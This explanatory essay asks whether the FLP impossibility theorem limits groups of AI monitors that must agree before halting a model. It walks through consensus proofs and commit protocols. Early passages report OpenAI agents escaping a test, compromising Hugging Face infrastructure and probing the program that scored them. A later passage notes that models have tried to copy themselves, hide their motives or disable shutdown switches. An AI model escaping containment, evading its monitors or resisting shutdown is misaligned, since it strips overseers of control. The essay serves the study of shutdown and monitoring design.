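# Does the FLP impossibility result limit AI monitors that must agree to halt a model?

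## The monitors, the switch and the basic terms

The FLP impossibility result is a theorem in distributed computing, the study of how separate computers work together by exchanging messages. It is named after Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson, who proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol (a fixed set of rules that doesn't use chance) can guarantee agreement among several programs when messages may take any length of time to arrive and one program may crash. The result matters most to designers of databases and other systems that keep several copies of the same data, but it may also bear on AI safety. Here, a monitor is a program, usually an AI model itself, that watches a deployed model and can vote to halt it. Suppose several monitors watch one model, and the model stops only when enough of them agree. If one monitor has failed, does the theorem mean that the model might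 never stop?

The answer depends on what exactly the monitors have to agree about, and on what the designer can assume about timing.

The question became more pressing in 2026, when companies and lawmakers took up how to stop a model that is already running. The legal scholar Perez (2026) reports in *The Law of Stop* that some 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test in July and reached the open internet, and that 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In September, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches for AI systems, as Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* for Scientific American.

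### Shutdown mechanisms in use and under discussion

A kill switch, or emergency shutdown system, lets an organisation such as a refinery or chemical plant quickly stop a process that it believes is contributing to harm. As Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), there is no single obvious place to put one for AI. An operator can intervene at many levels, from the chips and the data centre up to the software and network connections through which a model acts. Each level has its own owner, who may not be the model's developer. Interventions at the same level also vary in scope. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and broader actions may do more collateral damage. Blocking an internet address may be enough against a person who misuses a commercial model, but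 an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broad switches at once, and so more coordination.

OpenAI already runs a system of this kind. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal deployment and deployment to outside users. For research, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system tracks every job in which a model produces output and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

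The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* that monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of a model in training. When they find a possible problem, they raise an alert or, depending on the risk, pause the job, and the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, which OpenAI is working to remove. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all these requests until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed. The models that OpenAI serves to customers run on a more centralised system with its own shutdown arrangements. In this account,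 a monitor's finding goes straight to the switch without a vote among monitors, so requiring them to agree on a halt would add a step to what OpenAI has described.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require some companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's inference (its production of output), cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. After certain serious incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee,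 and Lieu wanted it passed before the present Congress ends, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill sets no deadline in seconds or minutes for stopping a model, and no rule for how a company's own monitors should reach the decision to stop it.

Other rules offer little more. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure, but such provisions rarely specify who may stop a system and when.

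### Why more than one monitor

One monitor wired to one switch could do all of this, but a single monitor can crash, the watched model can deceive it, and an attacker can take it over. The July incident gives some reason to worry about the last two. The OpenAI agents tried to evade the automated program that scored them, and outside investigators quoted by Perez judged that the attack seemed to be mainly an effort to understand how that scorer worked. Unlike the monitors discussed here, the scorer had no power to halt anything, but the agents did target a program that judged them.

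A lone monitor can also stop the service wrongly. Perez uses the stop button beside an escalator to illustrate both this failure and the opposite one, failing to stop when necessary. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. But anyone can press such a button without cause, and a sudden stop can injure people.

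Missing stops seem to be the common failure among AI incidents. Perez had two language models code a collection of reported harms, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 cases retained, there was no stop. That figure doesn't show how common wrongful stops are, because a collection of harms done by AI tends to leave out models that were halted needlessly.

Halting a widely used model is expensive, whether or not the halt is justified. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access did not return until 1 July. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even when one is trivial to build, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. False alarms from a monitor would presumably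 make them even more reluctant.

Using several monitors with a voting rule offers some protection against both failures. How much depends on how independent the monitors are, since the same trick may work on three copies of one model. A rule that prevents wrong halts can also make it harder to reach a correct one when a monitor stops responding.

### Monitors A, B and C

Three monitors, A, B and C, watch one deployed model. Each reads the model's outputs and action log, reaches a verdict of "halt" or "continue", and can send messages to the other monitors and to a switch, the component that stops the model at one site. We write n for the number of monitors, f for the number of faulty monitors the design must tolerate, and k for the number of halt votes needed to stop the model. In the basic case n = 3, f = 1 and k = 2, so any two monitors can stop the model but one alone cannot. We add a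 fourth monitor, D, where three are too few to tolerate a compromised monitor.

The number of switches also matters. With one switch, all the votes go to the same place, and the model stops when the switch has received k of them. Control Room is partly similar, in that a single system holds the record of which jobs must stop.

With many switches, the model runs at separate sites, such as Dublin and Singapore, and each vote has to reach every site. Suppose A and B both vote to halt. Both votes reach Dublin within a second, but B's message to Singapore sits in a queue for an hour. For that hour the model is off in Dublin and running in Singapore. In some deployments this is only a delay, but in others the mismatch between sites could itself do damage. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and that a global one is almost impossible. Control Room's 35 seconds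 are a small case of the same difficulty, because the record changes in one place but the refusal has to happen wherever the software is running, and a cached permission can apparently outlast the stop order for a short time.

### Processes, faults and timing

In distributed computing, a process is a running program that has its own memory and gets information about other processes only through messages. The monitors and the switches are processes. B's verdict has no effect on A until A receives a message from B, such as "B votes halt". The watched model is not one of these processes, because it takes no part in the vote.

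A process has a crash fault when it follows the protocol, then stops permanently without warning. The crash can come between two messages. For example, the server running C might lose power after C has sent its vote to A but before it sends the same vote to B.

A process with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way. An attacker in control of C could make it send "halt" to A and "continue" to B, or make it send nothing, so a crash is a special case of Byzantine behaviour. A compromised monitor should be modelled as having a Byzantine fault. A monitor that the watched model has fooled still follows the protocol and sends everyone the same vote, but the vote is wrong. The theory of agreement does not count this as a fault, because it treats the monitors' first verdicts as inputs.

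The other part of the description is timing. In a synchronous system, there are known limits on how long a message can take and how slowly a process can run. If those limits together guarantee that a working monitor's vote arrives within two seconds, and C's vote has not arrived by then, A can safely treat C as crashed. In an asynchronous system, every message eventually arrives, but there is no bound on delay or processing speed, and there are no usable clocks. Even if C has been silent for an hour, A cannot tell whether C has crashed or is only slow. Partial synchrony lies between the two. Either bounds exist but nobody knows them, or they hold only from some unknown moment on.

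Designers use the asynchronous model, in which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved their theorem, even though it may seem too pessimistic for a modern data centre. A protocol that needs no timing assumptions stays correct when the network is overloaded or an attacker slows it down, and an incident serious enough to require a halt could easily involve either. OpenAI's 35-second bound covers only part of the path. It starts at the decision to stop, so it excludes the time monitors take to notice a problem and agree on a verdict.

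### Safety, liveness and consensus

Computer scientists sort the requirements on a protocol into two kinds. A safety property guarantees that something bad never happens, for example that the switch never stops the model on fewer than two halt votes. Any violation happens at a definite moment, which an engineer can find in the logs. A liveness property guarantees that something good eventually happens, for example that the model eventually stops once A and B have both voted to halt. No finite wait violates this guarantee, because even after an hour the model may still stop.

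These terms don't match ordinary talk about AI safety. People at an AI company probably care most that a dangerous model stops, which is a liveness property rather than a safety property. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a protocol can satisfy liveness perfectly and still stop the model a week too late.

Consensus is a particular combination of such requirements. Each process starts with one of two values, here "halt" or "continue", and must at some point make a final decision for one of them. A protocol solves consensus if it meets three conditions:

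- Termination: every non-faulty process eventually decides, in every run that the assumptions permit. If C crashes, A and B still each reach a decision.
- Agreement: all processes that decide choose the same value. A never settles on "halt" while B settles on "continue".
- Non-triviality: each of the two values is a possible outcome. Some runs end in "halt" and others in "continue", so a protocol that halts the model every time does not qualify.

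Agreement is a safety property, and termination is a liveness property. When the only faults are crashes, any two of the three conditions are easy to meet, but meeting all three together is difficult. If the monitors need not agree, each can decide according to its own verdict. If the outcome may always be the same, they can all decide "halt" without exchanging a message. If they need not always reach a decision, they can exchange votes, wait for all three to arrive and go with the majority, but if one monitor crashes before voting, the others wait forever.

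The definition of consensus doesn't require the decision to be correct. If the watched model has fooled all three monitors, they can all decide "continue" and still satisfy the definition.

### A switch that works and a model that does not resist

From here on, we assume that a triggered switch works and that the model does not resist it. Both assumptions are generous. A clever model can copy itself across the internet, hide its motives or disable the switch, and models have already tried all three, according to Semafor. Lieu and Moran's bill lists sabotage of a shutdown instruction among the incidents that would allow the government to step in, and Perez treats the possibility of strategic resistance as what separates AI agents from escalators, process plants and railways. A real deployment would need to solve these problems before the details of voting mattered much. We set them aside to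 isolate one remaining failure, in which the switch would stop the model but the model keeps running because the monitors have not managed to agree.

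## What the FLP theorem says and why it is true

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can rule out this failure in an asynchronous system. They had in mind the transaction commit problem, in which database sites that have worked on the same transaction must all install its results or all discard them.

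In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Lynch (2025) recalls that Fischer wanted an algorithm for databases of this kind, while she had reached the same question from pure theory. In the summer of 1982 they looked both for an algorithm and for a proof that none exists. They found the proof, and some leading researchers couldn't quite believe it and checked it several times. The possibility that a single process stops is enough to rule out an algorithm, yet systems researchers had been arguing informally that their own commit algorithms worked.

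The theorem reads: "No consensus protocol is totally correct in spite of one fault." Here, a protocol is totally correct if it satisfies agreement and non-triviality and reaches a decision in every run the premises permit.

### The premises

- There are at least two processes, and each is deterministic. Its present state and the message it receives fix what it does next.
- The system is asynchronous, with no synchronised clocks, so a protocol cannot rely on time-outs.
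- No process can detect that another has crashed.
- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but messages may overtake one another.
- At most one process crashes.
- Each of the two values, "halt" and "continue", is the outcome of at least one run.
- A decision is final. A process writes it once and cannot change it.

Some of these premises make the designer's task easier, so the impossibility result is stronger for showing that agreement still cannot be guaranteed. The processes have unlimited memory and never send false messages. A process can also send one message to all the others in a single step, so C cannot lose power after sending its vote to A but before sending it to B.

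Giving each monitor its own clock doesn't help either. *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (Albouy, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2026) allows every process a private clock that runs at its own pace and can set local time-outs, but consensus remains unsolvable even if only one process may crash.

The theorem also applies to a very weak form of consensus. Consensus normally requires every non-faulty process to decide, but for the proof Fischer and colleagues require only that some process eventually does. The decision need not follow the votes in any sensible way. A protocol could halt the model on B's vote alone, or against a majority, as long as each outcome occurs from some set of starting votes. If no protocol can guarantee even this, none can guarantee that every live monitor learns the majority verdict.

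### States, steps and bivalence

The proof works with states of the whole system, each consisting of the internal state of every process and all messages sent but not yet received. In one step, a single process receives a waiting message (or finds nothing), computes, and sends a finite number of new messages. Because the processes are deterministic, the only things left open at each step are which process moves next and which message, if any, it receives. Whatever determines these is called the scheduler. The proof treats the scheduler as an adversary, although in a real network it is mostly congestion and chance.

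Under the theorem's premises, the scheduler may permanently stop at most one process and must eventually deliver every message sent to the others.

A state is bivalent if the scheduler can still lead the monitors to either "halt" or "continue". In a univalent state, only one decision remains possible, even if no monitor can detect this yet. Once any monitor has decided, the state must be univalent, because agreement forbids a second decision value. A run that stays in bivalent states forever therefore never reaches a decision. Fischer and colleagues assume that some protocol is totally correct and then construct such a run.

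The proof begins with a lemma about order. Suppose a message is waiting for A and another for C. The system ends up in the same state whether A or C receives its message first, because a step changes only the process that takes it and the pool of messages. More generally, if two sequences of steps can both start from the same state and have no process in common, the scheduler can run them in either order with the same result.

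### A start from which both outcomes are possible

We begin with a protocol for A, B and C that ends in "continue" when all three start with "continue" and in "halt" when all three start with "halt". We then change one vote at a time.

| Start | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | continue | continue | continue |
| 2 | halt | continue | continue |
| 3 | halt | halt | continue |
| 4 | halt | halt | halt |

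Suppose the votes alone determined the outcome of each start. Start 1 gives "continue" and start 4 gives "halt", so the outcome must change between them. Say it changes between starts 2 and 3, which differ only in B's vote.

If B crashes before taking a step, A and C must still reach a decision, because the protocol tolerates one crash. They hold the same votes in both starts and receive nothing from B, so the same sequence of steps is possible from both starts and leads to the same decision. If that decision is "halt", start 2 can end in "halt" as well as "continue". If it is "continue", start 3 can end either way. One of the two starts is therefore bivalent, which contradicts the assumption. If the change comes elsewhere in the table, the same argument works with A or C as the monitor that crashes.

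The theorem requires only that each outcome occurs from some starting set of votes, not that a unanimous vote decides the outcome. Changing one vote at a time can turn any starting set into any other.

The outcome can be open even if B never crashes. B may just be slow, and A and C cannot tell a slow monitor from a crashed one before they decide. From a bivalent start, the result depends on delays as well as on the monitors' verdicts.

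### Delivering a message while the outcome stays open

Every message to a working process must eventually arrive, so the scheduler cannot keep the outcome undecided by withholding a crucial message forever. The central lemma shows that it doesn't need to. Let S be a bivalent state, and let e be the delivery of a waiting message to a process B. Starting from S, the scheduler can choose other steps to take before e, if necessary, so that the state after e is still bivalent.

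Suppose the opposite, that delivering e settles the outcome no matter when it happens. Both outcomes are reachable from S, so delivering e must settle "continue" at some moments and "halt" at others. Say that delivering e at S settles "continue". Along the steps from S to a state where delivering e would settle "halt", there must be a single step e′, taken from some state X, that changes the outcome of delivering e. From X, delivering e settles "continue", whereas taking step e′ and then delivering e settles "halt".

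If e′ is a step by another monitor, say A, taking e and then e′ from X leads to the same state as taking e′ and then e. But the outcome is already fixed as "continue" after e, and it is fixed as "halt" after e′ followed by e. One state cannot have both fixed outcomes, so this case is impossible.

If e′ is also a step by B, the order can matter, because B can remember which message came first. As Lynch describes it, the whole decision then depends on the order in which two messages arrive at one place in the network. Suppose the scheduler leaves B idle at X. A and C have to be able to decide without B, because they can't tell whether it has crashed. They run until one of them has decided, and the resulting state is called Z.

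B was only slow, however, so it can still take steps e and e′. B took no part in what A and C did, so the lemma about order applies again. If B takes step e, the system reaches the same state as if B had taken e before A and C acted, and the outcome is "continue". If B takes e′ and then e, the outcome is "halt". Both outcomes are therefore reachable from Z, where a monitor has already made a final decision. That would break agreement, so this case is impossible too, and the lemma holds.

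### A run that never decides

To build the endless run, the scheduler begins in a bivalent starting state and puts A, B and C in a queue. It takes the monitor at the front and the oldest message waiting for it, and uses the lemma to find a series of steps that ends with delivering that message and leads to another bivalent state. If no message is waiting, the monitor takes an empty step instead. The scheduler then moves that monitor to the back of the queue and repeats the process with the next one.

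Each turn takes a finite number of steps, so every monitor keeps working and every message arrives. Each turn also ends in a bivalent state, so no monitor ever decides. The premises permit this run, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol always reaches a decision.

No monitor crashes in this run. The proof uses the possibility of a crash twice, once to find the bivalent start and once when B is idle, because a protocol that tolerates a crash must let the other monitors continue without a silent one. A protocol that always waits for all three votes fails more simply, when one monitor crashes before voting. So the model may keep running because two monitors are waiting for a crashed one, or because three working monitors keep exchanging messages without reaching a decision.

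### The window of vulnerability

Fischer and colleagues observed that the asynchronous commit protocols of their day all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period when one delayed or inaccessible process can make the whole algorithm wait indefinitely. Their theorem implies that every asynchronous commit protocol has such a window.

Suppose B and C send their votes to A, which counts them and announces the result. There is then a window, from when B and C vote until the announcement reaches them, in which they depend on A. If A goes silent during this window, B and C could compare votes and decide without it. But A may already have decided and told a switch, and their decision might contradict A's. A designer can shorten this window or move it to another part of the protocol, but cannot remove it without changing one of the theorem's premises.

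When a process crashes therefore matters more than whether it crashes. In the same paper, Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that always reaches agreement if a strict majority of the processes are working at the start and none crashes later. The protocol does not require advance knowledge of which processes have already crashed.

With three monitors, each live monitor first announces itself and waits to hear from one other. It then sends everyone its vote and the name of the monitor it heard from. Next it waits for the same information from that monitor, from the one that monitor heard from, and so on back along the chain. From these reports, every live monitor can work out the same core group, whose members are all linked to one another and have heard from nobody outside the group. Each live monitor then decides by applying the same rule to the core group's votes.

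If C never started, A and B hear from each other and form the core. If all three are alive but A and B hear from each other first, they again form the core. C then adopts the result of their votes, and its own vote doesn't count. In larger systems, each process waits until it and the processes it has heard from make up a majority, so there can be only one core.

A monitor that fails to boot is therefore harmless here. But if C announces itself to A and then dies, A may wait forever for C's second message. An incident that overloads or attacks monitors while they are voting is much more likely to cause this failure than a monitor that never started.

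### What the theorem does not claim

In the endless run, no monitor ever decides. The theorem does not imply that monitors will reach contradictory decisions, because a designer can preserve agreement in every run by giving up the guarantee of an answer. That is often the better choice for a database, since a transaction can usually wait. The tradeoff is less comforting when a possibly dangerous model keeps running while the monitors are undecided.

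The proof shows that an endless run exists, not that one is likely, and the scheduler has to choose its steps very carefully to produce one. *Fast Deterministic Consensus in a Noisy Environment* (Aspnes, 2018) examines what happens when chance interferes with those choices. In its protocol, processes that prefer one value race against those that prefer the other. Slower processes adopt the preference of the faster ones when the faster ones all agree, and a process decides once it is far enough ahead of every process that prefers the other value.

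To prevent a decision, the scheduler must keep the fastest processes in lockstep. Aspnes adds random noise to the scheduler's timing and proves that the expected work per process then grows only logarithmically with the number of active processes. The processes in this model share memory instead of sending messages, so the bound does not directly apply to monitors on a network. Still, the result suggests that ordinary timing irregularities can be enough to end a run that would otherwise never reach a decision.

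The monitors can also supply the randomness themselves. The distributed-computing blog Decentralized Thoughts explains that an endless run still exists in that case but has probability zero.

Fischer and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that their results "do not show that such problems cannot be 'solved' in practice". They saw a need for "more refined models of distributed computing", with realistic assumptions about timing, and for less strict requirements, such as termination with probability 1. According to the Dijkstra Prize citation, which Lynch reprints, the theorem led system designers to clarify the circumstances under which their systems work. A designer of monitors can likewise treat the theorem's premises as a list of things to change.

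### A proof checked by computer

A computer has also checked a proof of the theorem. *A constructive proof for FLP* (Bisping, Brodmann and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) is a formal proof written in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results.

They formalised Hagen Völzer's later argument, from 2004, rather than the original one. For each process, Völzer asks which decisions the others could still reach if that process stayed silent. If the outcome is still open in this sense, then for any given process, the system can always reach a state where both decisions are possible without it. Repeating this produces an endless run, much as in the original proof.

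Bisping and colleagues assume that there are finitely many processes, at least two of them, and that each sends finitely many messages per step. They then suppose that a protocol has all of the following properties:

- No run produces two different decisions.
- Any decision is a value with which some process started.
- From every reachable state, all the processes except any chosen one can still reach a decision among themselves.
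- In every endless run that delivers all messages to working processes, each process eventually decides or stops.

Isabelle confirms that these suppositions lead to a contradiction. The formal work also filled some gaps. Völzer had assumed that the definitions alone imply that a decision by one process fixes the outcome, but the formal proof also needed agreement and the continued ability to decide. Proving that the endless run delivers every message was "quite cumbersome". Bisping and colleagues also constructed a two-process system that fits their definitions, to make sure that the theorem was not true merely because nothing satisfied them.

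The formal definitions do not restrict what a message contains or what a process remembers, so the theorem applies whether monitors exchange single votes, complete lists of votes or long written arguments.

### The 2026 objection

In the preprint *Consensus In Asynchrony*, Klianev (2026) argues that the theorem applies much more narrowly. Klianev keeps the asynchronous network, the deterministic processes and the single possible crash, but has at least five processes agree on a vector (a list of everyone's starting values with at most one missing) instead of one bit. Each process then applies the same rule to this list to compute "halt" or "continue", with a fixed answer for ties. In Klianev's view, Fischer and colleagues reached their result only because they treated a tied vote as undecidable and assumed that agreement on a vector was just as impossible as agreement on a bit.

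Changing the task does not avoid the theorem. Klianev concludes that binary consensus is possible in an asynchronous system with one crash, which is what Fischer and colleagues proved impossible. The theorem still covers a protocol that first agrees on a list and then computes a bit from it, and the machine-checked proof allows messages and memory to hold lists. Klianev is right that agreement on such a list would yield agreement on a bit. But since agreement on a bit is impossible, agreement on the list is impossible too.

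The objection also rests on confusing bivalence with a tied vote. The proof doesn't involve counting votes, and a rule for breaking ties doesn't eliminate bivalent states. Suppose A and B start with "halt" and C with "continue". Each monitor waits for two votes, including its own, and treats a tie as "continue". A hears from B first, sees two votes for "halt" and decides "halt". C hears from A first, sees a tie and decides "continue". The tie rule worked as intended, but the monitors still disagree because they counted different votes.

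Albouy and colleagues reach the same conclusion about vectors by describing a problem as the sets of different decisions that may occur together in a run. Each permitted set is a point, and a line joins two points if one set contains the other. If at least one crash is possible, the problem is solvable exactly when the lines connect all the points. Consensus on a bit has two points, one for runs in which everybody decides "halt" and one for runs in which everybody decides "continue", and no line joins them. Consensus on a vector is no easier, because it has a separate point for each possible vector. The points would be connected if runs with mixed decisions were permitted, which gives up agreement, or if runs with no decision were permitted, which gives up termination.

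Klianev's algorithm must therefore fail in some cases, including the following one with five processes. Each process first sends out its starting value and waits to receive three others' values. It then proposes a list of the values with one gap. Suppose the first and second processes miss each other's values, the third and fourth miss each other's, and the fifth crashes after sending its value but before making a proposal. The four live processes then make four proposals, each with a different gap.

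A process can finish this phase if it receives three identical proposals, which is impossible here. Otherwise, the processes need to send second proposals with complete lists. Before a process can do so, it must receive three relayed first proposals from each of three others. After the crash, each of the others can relay only two to it, because a process doesn't relay its own proposal or the recipient's, and the fifth process made none. The four remaining processes therefore wait forever. Klianev's argument for termination leaves out this relay requirement, but the argument for agreement depends on it, so deleting the requirement would not repair the algorithm.

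Klianev also reports an experiment with 23,474,025 configurations of a five-process system in which 4 of the 20 links were faulty at each step. The processes agreed on a vector in every configuration and failed to agree on a bit in 209, all of them ties. But the system was synchronous and the faults were in its links, so the experiment did not test unbounded delay or a crashed process, and it cannot show that a protocol survives both together. In the five-process case above, the algorithm runs into the window of vulnerability it was meant to remove.

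## The nonblocking requirement

Klianev's algorithm left four working processes waiting for a fifth that had crashed. Database engineers call this blocking, and they were designing protocols to avoid it before Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved their theorem. The word "nonblocking" has two meanings, so a protocol described that way may not be what the monitors need.

In *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, Skeen (1981) calls a protocol nonblocking if working sites never have to wait for a failed site to recover. In Skeen's protocols, no site passes through the same state twice, so a site that never gets stuck must finish in a finite number of steps. A protocol that is nonblocking in this sense will therefore reach a decision.

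Robert Constable, a computer scientist at Cornell University, used "nonblocking" in a weaker sense in a 2008 paper that he posted online in 2011. From every state the system can reach, any n − f live processes must still be able to reach a decision among themselves. Constable calls a protocol effectively nonblocking if there is also a known procedure for finding a path to that decision. With three monitors and f = 1, any two must always have some sequence of steps by which they can decide without the third. The definition doesn't guarantee that messages will arrive in the required order, so the protocol may never finish, even though it always remains possible for it to do so.

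The machine-checked proof by Bisping and colleagues relies on a similar condition, which they call pseudo-termination in *Theory FLPTheorem*, the part that contains the final contradiction.

### Two-phase commit run by the monitors

The simplest protocol for database transactions is two-phase commit. A coordinator sends the transaction to every site, and each site votes yes (commit) or no (abort). The coordinator collects the votes and announces the outcome, which is "commit" only if every site voted yes. No site can reverse a commit or an abort.

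This becomes a halting protocol if "halt" replaces commit and "continue" replaces abort. Monitor A, the coordinator, controls the switch in Dublin, B controls the one in Singapore and C the one in Toronto. Suppose the model must be either off at all three sites or running at all three. A halt now needs all three votes, so k = 3 instead of 2.

C votes "halt" and then hears nothing more, because A and B have both crashed. Skeen's analysis of this case shows that C cannot tell which of two things happened. B may have voted "continue", in which case no site has halted. Or all three may have voted "halt", and A sent the order to B but crashed before sending it to C, and B switched off Singapore before crashing too. Whether C halts or continues, it might contradict the other sites. It has to wait until A or B recovers, and if the crashes are permanent, it waits forever.

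A blocked database site has to keep the affected records locked. With monitors, the model in Toronto keeps running while C waits, so an outside observer sees the same thing as if C had decided to continue.

Having more survivors doesn't necessarily help. Raynal and Singhal, in IEEE Software, give an example with five participants in which the coordinator and two others crash. The two survivors can communicate, but neither has the outcome, and any decision they made on their own might differ from the coordinator's. *A Formal Framework for Predicting Distributed System Performance under Faults (Extended Version)* (2026) still describes blocking as inherent in two-phase commit. Its case study adds a cooperative termination protocol, in which blocked sites query the others for the outcome. This works if some live site has the outcome, but C has no site left to query.

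Skeen states that blocking a transaction always takes two crashes. In *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, Gray and Lamport (2004) say one is enough, because if the coordinator fails after every participant has declared itself ready, the others cannot know what it decided. They probably differ because Gray and Lamport allow messages to be lost, whereas in Skeen's network B and C would receive every order A sent and could compare what they had received.

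### Skeen's theorem and the third phase

Skeen's theorem uses two definitions to identify which protocols can block. The concurrency set of a state contains all the states that other sites might be in at the same time. A state is committable if a site can be in it only when every site has voted yes.

Suppose only one site is still working. It has to decide from its own state alone. It can safely abort if no other site could have committed. It can safely commit if it knows that everyone voted yes and no other site could have aborted. Skeen's theorem turns this into a test. A protocol is nonblocking if and only if it meets both of these conditions at every site:

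- No state has a concurrency set that contains both a commit state and an abort state.
- No noncommittable state has a concurrency set that contains a commit state.

In two-phase commit, the waiting state fails both conditions. A monitor that has voted "halt" and is waiting for the result has no information about how the others voted, and another monitor might already have halted or decided to continue.

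Skeen's solution, three-phase commit, adds a buffer state between waiting and commit. After receiving three "halt" votes, A sends "prepare to halt". B and C enter the prepared state and acknowledge the message. A sends the final order only after receiving both acknowledgments. No monitor can get more than one step ahead of another, so none has halted the model while any monitor is still waiting.

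| A monitor's state | What the others may be in, with two phases | What the others may be in, with three phases |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet voted | not yet voted, waiting, continue | not yet voted, waiting, continue |
| Waiting | not yet voted, waiting, continue, halt | not yet voted, waiting, continue, prepared |
| Prepared | (no such state) | waiting, prepared, halt |
| Halt | waiting, halt | prepared, halt |
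| Continue | not yet voted, waiting, continue | not yet voted, waiting, continue |

If the coordinator crashes, the live monitors choose a backup, which decides from its own state. If the concurrency set of that state contains "halt", the backup orders a halt; otherwise, it orders the model to continue. Before giving the order, it moves all the other live monitors into its own state and waits for them to acknowledge. If the backup then crashes, the next one will make the same decision.

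With this protocol, C can act after A and B crash. C is still waiting and never received "prepare to halt", so neither A nor B can have halted. C therefore decides to continue, and no other monitor's decision contradicts this. But all three monitors may have voted "halt", in which case the protocol has met its requirements and the model is still running despite a unanimous vote to halt it. Skeen notes that failures sometimes cause an abort even when a site has already reached the prepared state.

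The third phase also adds a round of messages. To reduce this overhead, Skeen suggests that only a few sites, though more than two, run the longer protocol. The transaction won't block as long as at least one of those sites stays up.

### Reliable crash reports

Three-phase commit reaches a decision as long as one site survives. This is consistent with the FLP theorem because Skeen makes much stronger assumptions about the network. Any two working sites can always communicate, and the network detects every crash, for example by a time-out, and reliably reports it. Fischer and colleagues allow neither time-outs nor any other way to detect a crash.

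Skeen and Stonebraker (1983), in *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*, concede that this is somewhat idealised, because they exclude time-outs caused by slow but working sites. They argue that a designer can tell slow sites from failed ones with as much confidence as desired by adjusting the time limit and adding checks. But some chance of a false crash report remains, and such a report can make three-phase commit fail badly.

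Suppose all three monitors vote "halt" and A sends "prepare to halt", but the connection to C is slow. B acknowledges the message. A's time-out for C expires, so A and B treat C as crashed and halt. Meanwhile, C's time-outs expire, so it treats A and B as crashed, makes itself the backup and, because it is still waiting, decides to continue. The model is now off in Dublin and Singapore but still running in Toronto. Under two-phase commit, the slow connection would only have delayed the halt in Toronto.

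A network that splits into groups and loses messages causes the same problem even when every site is working. Skeen and Stonebraker prove that no protocol can be nonblocking and keep the sites consistent in this case. In a run where two monitors, A and B, both end up halting, a split at the beginning would lead both to continue, and a split at the end would lead both to halt. There must be a first moment at which a split would lead one of them to halt. The step just before that moment changed the state of only one monitor, so the other would still continue, and the two would disagree.

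Later designs therefore let only a majority decide. Keidar and Dolev (1998), in *Increasing the Resilience of Distributed and Replicated Database Systems*, describe a version of three-phase commit, also due to Skeen, in which connected sites can commit or abort only if they form a majority. It stays consistent when the network splits, but even a connected majority can be unable to decide. Suppose A, B and C all vote "halt" and A enters the prepared state, but B and C lose contact with A before its message reaches them. B takes over, finds that it and C are both still waiting, and prepares to let the model continue. C agrees and then loses contact with B.

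If A and C now reconnect, they form a majority, but A is prepared to halt and C is prepared to continue. The rule requires two monitors that are waiting or prepared for the same outcome, so they can't choose either outcome. Keidar and Dolev fix this by having each site keep two extra counters. Any majority that stays connected for long enough can then decide, whatever failures came before. Sites outside the majority may still block, which Skeen and Stonebraker proved no protocol can always prevent. The basic version of the new protocol assumes that every site knows exactly which others it can reach.

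Choosing a backup coordinator is hard, and Skeen leaves the method open, suggesting a vote or a fixed ranking. Gray and Lamport knew of no earlier nonblocking protocol with a complete algorithm and a proof that it satisfied a clearly stated condition. They point out that a classic textbook doesn't explain what a process should do if two others both claim to be the current coordinator, and preventing that is as difficult as the commit problem.

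Gray and Lamport's own protocol, Paxos Commit, uses 2f + 1 coordinators and can make progress while at least f + 1 of them are working, so it needs three coordinators to tolerate one crash. With f = 0, it reduces to two-phase commit. Slow messages can never make Paxos Commit produce contradictory decisions, but it is guaranteed to be nonblocking only when enough of the network works and responds in time for long enough. Gray and Lamport adopt this condition because of the FLP theorem.

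### Which verdict plays the part of "commit"

The discussion so far has treated "halt" as commit. It could instead be treated as abort, and the choice matters because a commit protocol places different conditions on the two outcomes. In *How Fast can a Distributed Transaction Commit?*, Guerraoui and Wang define the general problem, non-blocking atomic commitment, by the agreement and termination conditions of consensus and a third condition called validity. Under validity, the processes may commit only if all of them vote yes, and they may abort only if at least one votes no or a failure occurs.

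A single no vote therefore forces an abort. Guerraoui, Hadzilacos and colleagues add in *The weakest failure detectors to solve Quittable Consensus and Non-Blocking Atomic Commit* that an abort can also be inevitable when a process crashes before voting, since the others can never learn that it would have voted yes.

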